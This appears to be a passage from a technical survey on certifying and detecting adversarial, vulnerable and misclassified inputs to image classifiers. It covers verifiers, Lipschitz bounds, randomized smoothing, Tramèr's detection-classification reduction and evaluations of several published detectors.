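A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. It divides the ε-ball into parts so that each ReLU unit is either on throughout a part or off throughout it. In the example, v is 0 whenever x is at least 0.5, and u is 0 whenever x is below 0.5. Interval bounds then give a lead of at least 0.05 in both parts, which completes the proof.

A network with n undecided units may need up to 2ⁿ parts, or about a billion for 30 units. Branch-and-bound methods reduce the work by computing bounds for each part and splitting it only if the bounds are inconclusive.

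*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on a shared set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

Bugs in a verifier can produce false proofs. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of problems help with this, one with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find and one with known answers.

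Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results. This is one reason verdicts very close to the boundary can be wrong.

### How much verifiers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

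| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

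The 2,994 timeouts alone account for about 35 days of computing if run one after another. They also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the CNN-7 has higher certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. The wide network's range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so either network could be more robust.

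Attacks can narrow such a range from above. As *LiST* (2026) explains, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

At 8/255, the best networks tested only with attacks reach 74% robust accuracy, according to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The best certified accuracy in the table is less than half that. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap doesn't mean that attacks miss half of the vulnerable images. Part of the gap arises because training a network to be easy to certify makes it less accurate, even on clean images. The CNN-7 trained for 8/255 misclassifies 43% of clean images, compared with about 5% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

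### Verifying similar inputs together

Most verifiers start afresh for each input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's complete verifier, BaVerLy, saves time by combining inputs:

1. Group inputs that receive the same class and switch on similar sets of units.
2. Analyse each ε-ball separately up to an intermediate layer.
3. Merge the resulting ranges and verify the remaining layers once for the whole group.
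4. If the proof fails, remove the input that may be vulnerable, analyse it alone, and continue with the rest.

Merging the images themselves works badly because even similar images are far apart in pixel space. The closest two MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than a typical ε. Later layers discard many of these differences.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying inputs one by one, and up to 4.1 times as fast, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to six. The speedup helps most when certifying a whole test set, because a live detector would have to wait for several similar inputs to arrive.

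### Variation between training runs

Certified accuracy can also depend heavily on chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They did the same for networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes for each.

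The MNIST networks were all about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. The largest gain is 9.85 points, so they argue that such gains may be due to lucky seeds. But they trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas most work on certified accuracy uses networks trained for robustness, which may vary much less between seeds. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the claimed gains, but it is a reason to repeat the earlier experiments with several seeds.

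The small number of images also matters. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97, so the seeds had produced real differences between networks. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so much of the variation there may come from the choice of images.

An operator should certify the exact network that will be deployed, and certify it again after retraining, because a new random seed could leave accuracy the same but greatly change the share of inputs that a certificate covers.

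### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound L limits how far the logits can move when the input moves:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here f(x) is the vector of all logits. If the logit margin exceeds √2·L·ε, no input change of ℓ2 size at most ε can alter the prediction. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves the inequality behind this rule. If the predicted class's logit falls by a and a rival's rises by b, the rival can overtake only if a + b is at least the logit margin. The logit vector then moves by at least √(a² + b²), which is at least (a + b)/√2. Since the input change moves the logit vector by at most L·ε, it can close a gap of at most √2·L·ε.

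With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margin must exceed 0.71. An input with a logit margin of 0.9 passes, and no perturbation smaller than 0.9/√2 = 0.64 can change its prediction. The earlier formula d_out/L has no √2 because its L directly limits the gap between two logits.

Finding a small enough L is the hard part. One valid bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, this bound is L = 1,024, and at ε = 0.5 the logit margin would have to exceed 724. The network probably stretches real inputs much less, but the proof has to allow for the worst case at every layer.

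A local bound can be much smaller than a global one. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, applies the formula d_out/L with an L that is valid only within a distance r of the input, so the proven radius can't exceed r. This local L must also be proven. Khazem estimates sensitivity from random changes, which can miss the steepest direction, and does not claim a certificate for the resulting networks.

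Lipschitz networks avoid the problem because their layers keep L small by design, usually at 1, so certification takes a single pass. The restriction lowers clean accuracy, although larger networks and more data help. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to about a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it reports certified accuracy 8 percentage points higher than earlier work at ε = 1 and 3 points higher at ε = 36/255. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated training images have added up to 8 points in some cases. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added about 5 points, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

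### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its architecture. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often. If that class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

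R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The formula works because moving the image slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the winning class can't suddenly lose its majority. R is the shortest distance the image would have to move before that class could lose it.

The system has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence bound and abstains if the bound doesn't exceed 1/2. With a bound that may be wrong 0.1% of the time, the system abstains if 520 of 1,000 copies receive the same class, because the bound is about 0.47. If all 1,000 receive the same class, the bound is 0.993 and R is 0.62. Increasing the sample to 100,000 copies, all receiving the same class, would raise R only to 0.95.

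A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. The radius in this example covers the largest ℓ2 change possible on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 (0.43), but not at 8/255 (1.74).

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and doesn't show which inputs are vulnerable in the original, so the operator must deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes hundreds or thousands of passes per input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes this as too slow for real-time use.

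### Rejecting every uncertified input

Any of these methods can serve as a detector if the system rejects every input it can't certify at ε. Tramèr traces this rule to Wong and Kolter (2018). Like a detector that measures the input margin perfectly, the resulting detector catches every change of size ε or less that alters the prediction, even if the attacker knows how the detector works.

The rule also rejects many clean inputs. For the CNN-7 trained for 8/255, certified accuracy is 21.7 percentage points below ordinary accuracy, so the system would reject 38% of the images that the network classifies correctly. For the CNN-7 trained for 2/255, it would reject 21% of correctly classified images. Tramèr notes that some rejected inputs are robust but the method failed to certify them.

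The operator can certify at ε/2 instead if the system needs to protect only the clean inputs it accepts. Suppose it accepts both a clean input x and an altered version z at a distance of at most ε. The point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so both certificates cover it and the classifier gives all three points the same class. An attack within ε of an accepted clean input therefore either leaves the class unchanged or is rejected.

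The CNN-7 certified at 2/255 thus has a robust accuracy with detection of at least 66.04% at 4/255. However, if the system would have rejected a clean input, an attacker may be able to perturb that input so that the system accepts it.

### Training a classifier to abstain

A designer can build the rejection rule into training. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson did this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) by adding a "reject" class with the logit

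f_reject = max over j ≠ ŷ of (f_j + ε·L_j)

L_j bounds how fast the gap between the logits of ŷ and class j can change. Suppose the two largest logits are 2.0 and 1.2, the others are much lower, and ε is 0.5. If every L_j is 1, the reject logit is 1.7, so the system accepts the input. If every L_j is 2, the reject logit is 2.2, so the system abstains.

"Reject" is never the correct label during training, so to reduce the loss, the network must score the true class more than ε·L_j above every other class j. The bounds L_j are fixed at test time, so certification needs only one forward pass.

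Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) train the classifier and detector together, with a learned reject logit. Their proof has to show that no wrong class can have a higher logit than both the true class and the reject class anywhere in the ε-ball. Suppose that, for some altered input, the logits are 0.8 for the true class, 1.1 for a wrong class and 1.5 for the reject class. The wrong class beats the true one, but the reject logit is highest, so the system rejects the input and the attack fails.

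This allows the system to accept a clean input even if the classifier would make errors nearby, as long as it rejects every nearby input that causes one. It could therefore reject fewer clean inputs than a rule that requires a constant prediction. The benefit seems small in practice, since the detector's certified error on CIFAR-10 was within 3% of what Tramèr calculates for the half-distance rule with an existing certified classifier.

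### Certified detection without retraining

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* starts from a limit on how confident a successful attack can be. The attack must erase the original class's lead, which is at least the clean logit margin, and then give the new class a lead of its own. If γ is the logit margin, this requires

γ(altered) + γ(clean) ≤ √2·L·ε

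With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the clean input's margin and the attacked input's margin in the wrong class add up to at most 0.71. If the clean margin is 0.5, the attack can therefore reach a margin of at most 0.21 in the wrong class. The detector can't measure the clean margin, but it can catch every such attack by flagging all inputs with a margin of up to 0.71. On SortNet, a Lipschitz network with L = 1, the method provably detected every attack.

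For ordinary pretrained networks, which have no useful proven L, the paper estimates L from a PGD attack on the incoming image. Substituting this estimate into the first of its two detectors cancels most of the terms, leaving a rule that flags an image exactly when PGD can change its prediction within ε. The second detector flags all of those images and possibly others. Both detectors are therefore closely related to Attack as Defense, and they also flag vulnerable clean images.

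The published error rates fit this description. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the second detector flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training reduced that share to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For a vision transformer at a budget of 0.1, the method caught every attack tested and flagged 3.6% of clean images.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial example in the tests, and 62% to 82% of these rejections also met the paper's condition for a formal guarantee. But checking that condition requires the margin of the clean original, which is available to a researcher who made the attack but not to an operator who receives a new image. The operator's protection therefore depends on whether PGD can move the image back across the decision boundary, and an informed attacker could look for images on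 which it fails.

### Certified detection of patches

An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small region by any amount, so a certificate for small changes to the whole image gives no protection against it. A common approach is to classify many copies of the image, each with a blank mask in a different place, and flag the image if any copy is classified differently from the unmasked image.

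An 8×8-pixel mask moved in steps of four pixels has 49 positions on a 32×32 image, and in at least one of them it completely covers any given 5×5 patch. Suppose the classifier gives the clean image the same class at every mask position, and a patch then changes its prediction for the unmasked image. When the mask covers the patch, the visible pixels are the same as in the clean image under that mask, so the classifier returns the original class. The detector flags the attack because the masked and unmasked predictions disagree.

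The guarantee covers only clean images on which all 49 masked predictions agree. If the class depends on one small region, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, a mask over that region may cause a false alarm. Each image also needs 50 passes through the classifier.

CrossCert (2024) instead cross-checks two patch defences. Like the other certified detectors above, it is guaranteed to catch certain attacks but may also flag clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* contrasts these detectors with an earlier one by Shumailov and colleagues, which is guaranteed not to flag clean images but may miss attacks.

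### A certificate for mild random changes

Kalita and Singh offer a much cheaper certificate with a weaker guarantee. It covers six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The threshold comes from measurements on sample images, as in the conformal method that Yun and colleagues use to limit false positives:

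1. Apply the six changes to each image in an unlabelled calibration set.
2. For each image, let R be √2 times the largest distance that any of the changes moves the logits.
3. Choose an error level β and set a threshold q by Yun and colleagues' ranking rule, so that R exceeds q for a new image with a chance of at most β. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest R.
4. Certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds q.

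The inequality behind the Lipschitz rule implies that a change can alter the prediction only if the logit margin is at most R. A certified image can therefore flip only if its R exceeds q, which has probability at most β if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images.

The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped by one of the changes. It is weaker for images that have already received a certificate. The fourth column of the next table gives this weaker limit, which is β divided by the share certified, and the last column gives the observed flips. The results are averages over 84 runs on four image datasets, with pretrained networks in which Kalita and Singh trained only the last layer.

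| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, guaranteed limit | Limit as a share of certified images | Certified and flipped, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 1% | 7.9% | 0.00% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 5% | 21.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 10% | 33.9% | 0.05% |

The observed rates are far below the limits, partly because most changes in the logits don't favour the strongest rival class. In the worst run at β = 0.05, 0.3% of images were both certified and flipped.

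The share of images certified at β = 0.05 ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The network was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest. The certificate does not guarantee a correct answer, but answers with larger logit margins are generally more likely to be correct.

Computing a new image's margin takes one pass and none of the six changes. Calibration takes seven passes per image but is done only once. The guarantee no longer holds if new images come from a different source than the calibration images. The certificate covered at most 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images in any setting, and none of these flipped.

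The certificate also does not protect against an attacker, who can choose the change that moves the logits furthest in the most harmful direction. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 brightness steps changed 6.1% of predictions. On another group of CIFAR-10 networks, PGD changed 98% of predictions with a budget of four brightness steps.

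## How hard the three detection tasks are compared with one another

Which kind of input is hardest to detect depends on why detection is hard. The detector may lack the information needed to decide, the calculation may take too long, or an opponent may adapt to the detector.

| Inputs to find | What settles the question | Would unlimited computation on the classifier settle it? | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
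| Vulnerable | The classifier, the norm and ε | Yes | None, because the inputs are unaltered |
| Misclassified | The true class | No | None if the inputs are clean |
| Adversarial | The input's history | No | Always |

### What unlimited computation would settle

Each of the 3,072 values in a stored CIFAR-10 image is a whole number from 0 to 255. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each can take at most 17 different values, so the ε-ball contains at most 17³⁰⁷² stored images, a number with 3,780 digits. No real computer could classify them all, but the number is finite, and checking whether any of them changes the classifier's prediction needs no labels. A complete verifier with unlimited time would also cover the fractional values that attacks usually allow. The only difficulty in detecting vulnerable inputs is therefore the amount of computation. This is why the logit margin is so useful on networks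 where, as Ngnawé and colleagues found, it ranks images in nearly the same order as the input margin.

Calculations on the classifier and its input alone can't determine whether a prediction is correct. In the one-dimensional example, input D lies at −0.40, and the classifier predicts minus when the true class is plus. Suppose the same classifier received the same number on a different task, where the true class was minus. Every calculation would give the same result, but the prediction would be correct. Labelled examples help by showing how often predictions of a certain kind are wrong, but they give only a probability of error unless the input fully determines the class.

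Computation also can't determine whether an input is adversarial. Inputs C and E have the same value and the same true class, so even a detector that knew the true class couldn't tell them apart. Attacks on real images may leave traces, but the attacker can partly control which ones.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A robust classifier must give altered images their true class, whereas a detector may reject them. Tramèr proves that, with unlimited computation, the option to reject at most doubles the size of attack that a model can withstand.

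The proof uses robust accuracy with detection. A system is robust with detection on a clean input if it accepts and correctly classifies that input, and rejects or correctly classifies every other input in the ε-ball. Suppose a system achieves this on 75% of clean inputs at distance ε. A new classifier, built from that system, handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If it accepts z, return its answer.
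2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the system's answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Let x be one of the 75%, with true class y, and let z be an altered version of x at a distance of at most ε/2.

- If the system accepts z, its answer is y, because z lies in the ε-ball around x.
- If the system rejects z, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x.
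- The search may find another input w before it finds x. Since w is within ε/2 of z and z is within ε/2 of x, w is within ε of x. The system accepts w, so its answer for w is y.

The new classifier therefore gives the right answer everywhere within ε/2 of x, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least 75%. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the system's, because it repeats every answer the system gives.

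A one-dimensional example shows how the search corrects an error. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the detector rejects everything from −0.10 to 0.02. A clean "plus" input at 0.03 is robust with detection at ε = 0.1, because the system rejects or answers "plus" for every point from −0.07 to 0.13. If an attacker moves the input to −0.02, the original classifier answers "minus". The new classifier searches from −0.07 to 0.03 and answers "plus", because the only accepted points in that range are above 0.02, where the original classifier answers "plus".

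Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages 000 and 111 differ in three places. The receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The reverse construction rejects every input that is vulnerable at ε/2. Let x be a clean input that the classifier gets right everywhere within ε/2. The system accepts x because no change up to that size alters the prediction. If the system also accepts an altered version within ε of x, the halfway argument from the discussion of certificates shows that the classifier gives it the same class as x, which is the true one.

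The system therefore rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original input and the altered one. Such a point always exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but not under every metric. For example, if every pair of different inputs were exactly 1 apart, every classifier would be robust at 1/2, no matter how it handled attacks at distance 1.

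This construction lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For the adversarially trained network PA20, protecting against attacks of up to 16/255 would reduce clean accuracy from 88.61% to at most 61.04%.

A practical version can replace the exact check with an attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) rejected a CIFAR-10 image if PGD could change an adversarially trained network's prediction within 2/255. They report that this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.8% to 63.4%, with rejected clean images counted as errors. But they report only 45.8% in a separate comparison of attacks on an adversarially trained network with rejection, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tramèr's proof doesn't cover this system, because PGD can miss a perturbation that would change the prediction and the proof requires a check out to 4/255.

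### Why the tasks are not equally hard

The reverse construction turns a detector of vulnerable inputs into a detector of attacks, but this does not show that the two tasks are equally hard. Tramèr's equivalence is between robust detection and robust classification, and finding vulnerable inputs is a different task from either.

Detecting vulnerable inputs, however accurately, doesn't make a classifier more robust. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's correct decisions are all vulnerable at 8/255, so a program that flags every image would catch every vulnerable input and could be wrong only about some of the 522 misclassified images. But it would be useless against attacks, because it would also reject every clean image, and its robust accuracy with detection would be zero.

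Detecting attacks would not reveal which clean inputs are vulnerable, because even a perfect attack detector would accept every clean input, including those whose predicted class a tiny change would flip.

The reductions also don't show how hard it is to detect clean misclassified inputs. Robust accuracy with detection counts a misclassified clean image as a failure whether or not the system accepts it, so even a perfect detector of clean errors would not change the score.

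Suppose an error detector also worked on altered images, flagging every wrong answer in the ε-ball around each clean image and never flagging a right one. Robust accuracy with detection would then equal clean accuracy, which is 94.78% for the ordinary network. Tramèr's construction would turn the network and its detector into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 94.78% at ε/2. Detecting every error regardless of its cause is therefore at least as hard as building a classifier whose robust accuracy matches its clean accuracy, ignoring computation and the factor of two in ε.

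### Limits of the reductions

The proofs rely on a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches have no such distance. If one patch turns x into z and a patch elsewhere turns z into w, then w differs from x in two places, so a detector tested against single patches may fail on w. By the same argument, a detector that withstands any two patches would give a slow classifier that withstands one, but withstanding two patches is a much stronger requirement for the detector than withstanding one.

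The measure also has no penalty for rejecting an altered image, however small or harmless the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a loss in which the penalty for rejecting an image depends on the size of the change. If the loss penalizes rejection only for unaltered images, and by as much as an error, it is the same as Tramèr's measure. If it penalizes every rejection as much as an error, the option to reject no longer helps.

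The reduction's most serious limit is that it turns a fast detector into a slow classifier. The classifier has to search the ball for an input the detector accepts, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr points out that the reduction doesn't rule out a robust detector for these tasks, because the classifier built from it would be too slow to use.

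The amount of training data stays the same, however, since both constructions use a trained system and add work only when it receives an input. Limits that hold regardless of computation therefore carry over from classifiers to detectors. Suppose every classifier with a certain clean accuracy fails on at least 30% of inputs at distance ε. Every detector with that clean accuracy must then fail on at least 30% at distance 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

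Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors on test images probably come from having too little data. If so, a claim that implies a far more robust classifier exists is surprising, even if that classifier would be slow. Tramèr offers this as a judgement about current methods, not as a proven result.

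### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check the published results of 14 detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the papers give error rates instead of robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr calculated a lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate)

The check can be applied to Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector, whose published results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% on CIFAR-10, for attacks of up to 2.9 in the ℓ2 norm. By the reduction, a slow classifier then exists with a robust accuracy of at least 75% for attacks of up to 1.45. The best classifier that Tramèr could find had a robust accuracy of 30% at that distance. Either the detector implies a huge advance in robust classification, which Miller and colleagues did not mention, or the attacks they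 tested it with were too weak.

The next table adds five cases, including feature squeezing, the density and uncertainty detector of Feinman et al., and detectors by Raghuram et al., Roth et al. and Yu et al.

| Detector | Dataset and ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
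| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beats the best known one. Tramèr describes all 12 results as far beyond the state of the art. That description fits Miller and colleagues' detector but seems too strong for a result of 7% against 5%, although the left-hand figures are lower limits, so the actual claims could be higher.

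Most of the 12 results come from fixed attacks, but Raghuram and colleagues used attacks aimed at the detector. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 5%, and their detector missed up to 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of up to 20%, which gives the 56% in the table. On MNIST, they reported good results against changes of up to 8.9 in the ℓ2 norm. That is well above the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, and the paper's search must have missed such attacks.

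Passing or failing the check doesn't prove that a detector is strong or weak. The reference figures can also change. Palumbo and colleagues reported 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a second system, which also trains on the unlabelled images it has to classify. They note that this is below 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound. But 79% is only the best robust accuracy at 4/255 that Tramèr knew of in 2022 for classifiers trained without extra data, and a better classifier would raise it.

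### Certified systems

Certified results avoid the problem of weak attacks. Tramèr compared a 2020 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with the detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues described earlier. The classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, so the reduction gives a detector with a certified accuracy of at least 39% at 8/255. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which is fast enough to use, has a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier has 33% (at 8/255) and their detector has 32% (at 16/255).

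Tramèr takes the match as support for the view that current methods can detect attacks about twice as large as those they can classify correctly. But the evidence is only two pairs of figures, and unlimited computation would improve certificates, since checking every point in the ball around each input would certify every robust input. A newer classifier, the CNN-7 network from the 2026 verification competition, has also passed both figures at the larger distance. Its certified accuracy is 35.49% at 8/255, which gives a detector with at least that figure at 16/255.

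### Checking the layer-inconsistency detector

The same arithmetic applies to the detector by Yun and colleagues, which looks for abrupt changes between layers. The system resisted 99.3% of fixed PGD attacks at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5% and a classifier that was wrong on 7.5% of clean images. Tramèr's formula corrects this to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 86.8%. That implies a classifier with at least 86.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% reference. This comparison would have been a useful warning, as attacks aimed at the detector reduced the corrected figure to between 15% and 19%.

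Yun and colleagues also paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier and reported that the system resisted at least 93.3% of detector-aware attacks at 8/255. This figure is comparable with the 79% only after the same two corrections, for the classifier's errors on clean images and for clean images the detector rejects. If the classifier's clean accuracy is A, the comparable figure is at most 0.933 × A, and the 5% false positive rate may lower it by up to five percentage points.

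If the clean accuracy is 80%, the comparable figure would be between 70% and 75%, which is plausible. If the clean accuracy is 90%, the figure would be between 79% and 84%, which would match or beat the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. The claim passes the check if the clean accuracy is below about 85% and fails if it is above about 90%.

### One score, vulnerable inputs and attacks

Testing one score on two tasks removes some of the differences between studies. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the size of the network's gradient as a sign that an image is vulnerable, and then uses the same score to detect attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, one threshold flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images and all the images from two other attacks.

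A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to evade the detector succeeded 78% of the time, but it needed a median ℓ2 change of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary version. A score that works for both tasks against ordinary attacks may therefore still fail to detect adversarial inputs designed to evade it.

### One score, clean errors and attacks

Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's stability reveals errors, attacks or both. They apply the six mild changes used for their certificate and compute

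consistency score = ½ × (share of changes that keep the predicted class) + ½ × (1 − average change in MSP)

If five of the six changes keep the class and the MSP shifts by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89. A low score marks the input as suspicious.

The consistency score detected errors on clean images less well than MSP. Kalita and Singh took convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the last layer. On these networks, the score's average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

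The attack tests used 14 other networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish, so their results shouldn't be compared with the 0.057. The next table gives these networks' results on both tasks. The attacks are fixed PGD attacks.

| Score | Clean errors | Attacks, 2/255 | Attacks, 4/255 | Attacks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.920 | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
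| Share of changes that keep the class | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |

MSP still contains information about the attack when its AUROC is 0.023, because PGD pushes images so far into the wrong class that they nearly always have higher confidence than clean ones. A detector that flagged high MSP would have an AUROC of 0.977 at 8/255, but a detector of clean errors has to flag low MSP. An attack that stops at the decision boundary would also leave low confidence, so whether to flag high or low MSP depends on the attack as well as the task.

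Kalita and Singh explain why stability adds so little on clean images. Whether a prediction changes depends, by the inequality behind their certificate, on the logit margin and on how far the logits move. The network's output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if the logits move different distances for right and wrong predictions with the same margin. When they compared images with similar margins, the distance moved separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

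An attack breaks this pattern because it gives the wrong class a large margin that blurring or compression can partly undo. Random noise has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score detected errors better than the logit margin, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Stability therefore helps when something has inflated the network's confidence, whether or not it was an attack. However, a detector that combined stability with confidence needed labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh trained it on other kinds of corruption, the gain on noise was only 0.002.

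Averaging the confidence over flipped and shifted copies detected clean errors better than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920, contrary to the prediction that no score based on altered copies would do so. Unlike the consistency score, this average uses the copies to improve the confidence estimate and does not measure how much they disagree.

Kalita and Singh also ran a detector-aware attack on four of the networks, whose objective includes a term that rewards stability. At 4/255 and a moderate weight on this term, the attack still changed 70% of predictions, and the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. At a high weight, AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks changed the prediction, so this AUROC mostly reflects failed attacks. They tried only one such objective and do not claim robustness.

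### GraN

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, test one kind of score on seven causes of error. GraN measures how strongly the network's weights would change if it trained on its own prediction:

1. Classify the image and record the predicted class.
2. Smooth the image slightly and run the network again.
3. Compute the loss of the new output, with the recorded class treated as the correct one.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each layer's weights, and add up the absolute values in each layer.
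5. Feed these sums, one per layer, into a logistic regression that estimates the chance of an error.

GraN is closely related to MSP. If GraN skips the smoothing and uses the usual cross-entropy loss, its sum for the last layer's weights is 2 × (1 − MSP) × ‖h‖₁, where h is the vector of features entering that layer. Smoothing adds a check for stability, and the earlier layers add information about how the network reached its answer.

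The next table gives GraN's AUROC. All the attacks are fixed, and the two versions of BIM are the ones Feinman and colleagues used in their tests.

| Cause of the error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.919 |
| BIM, continued | 0.992 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
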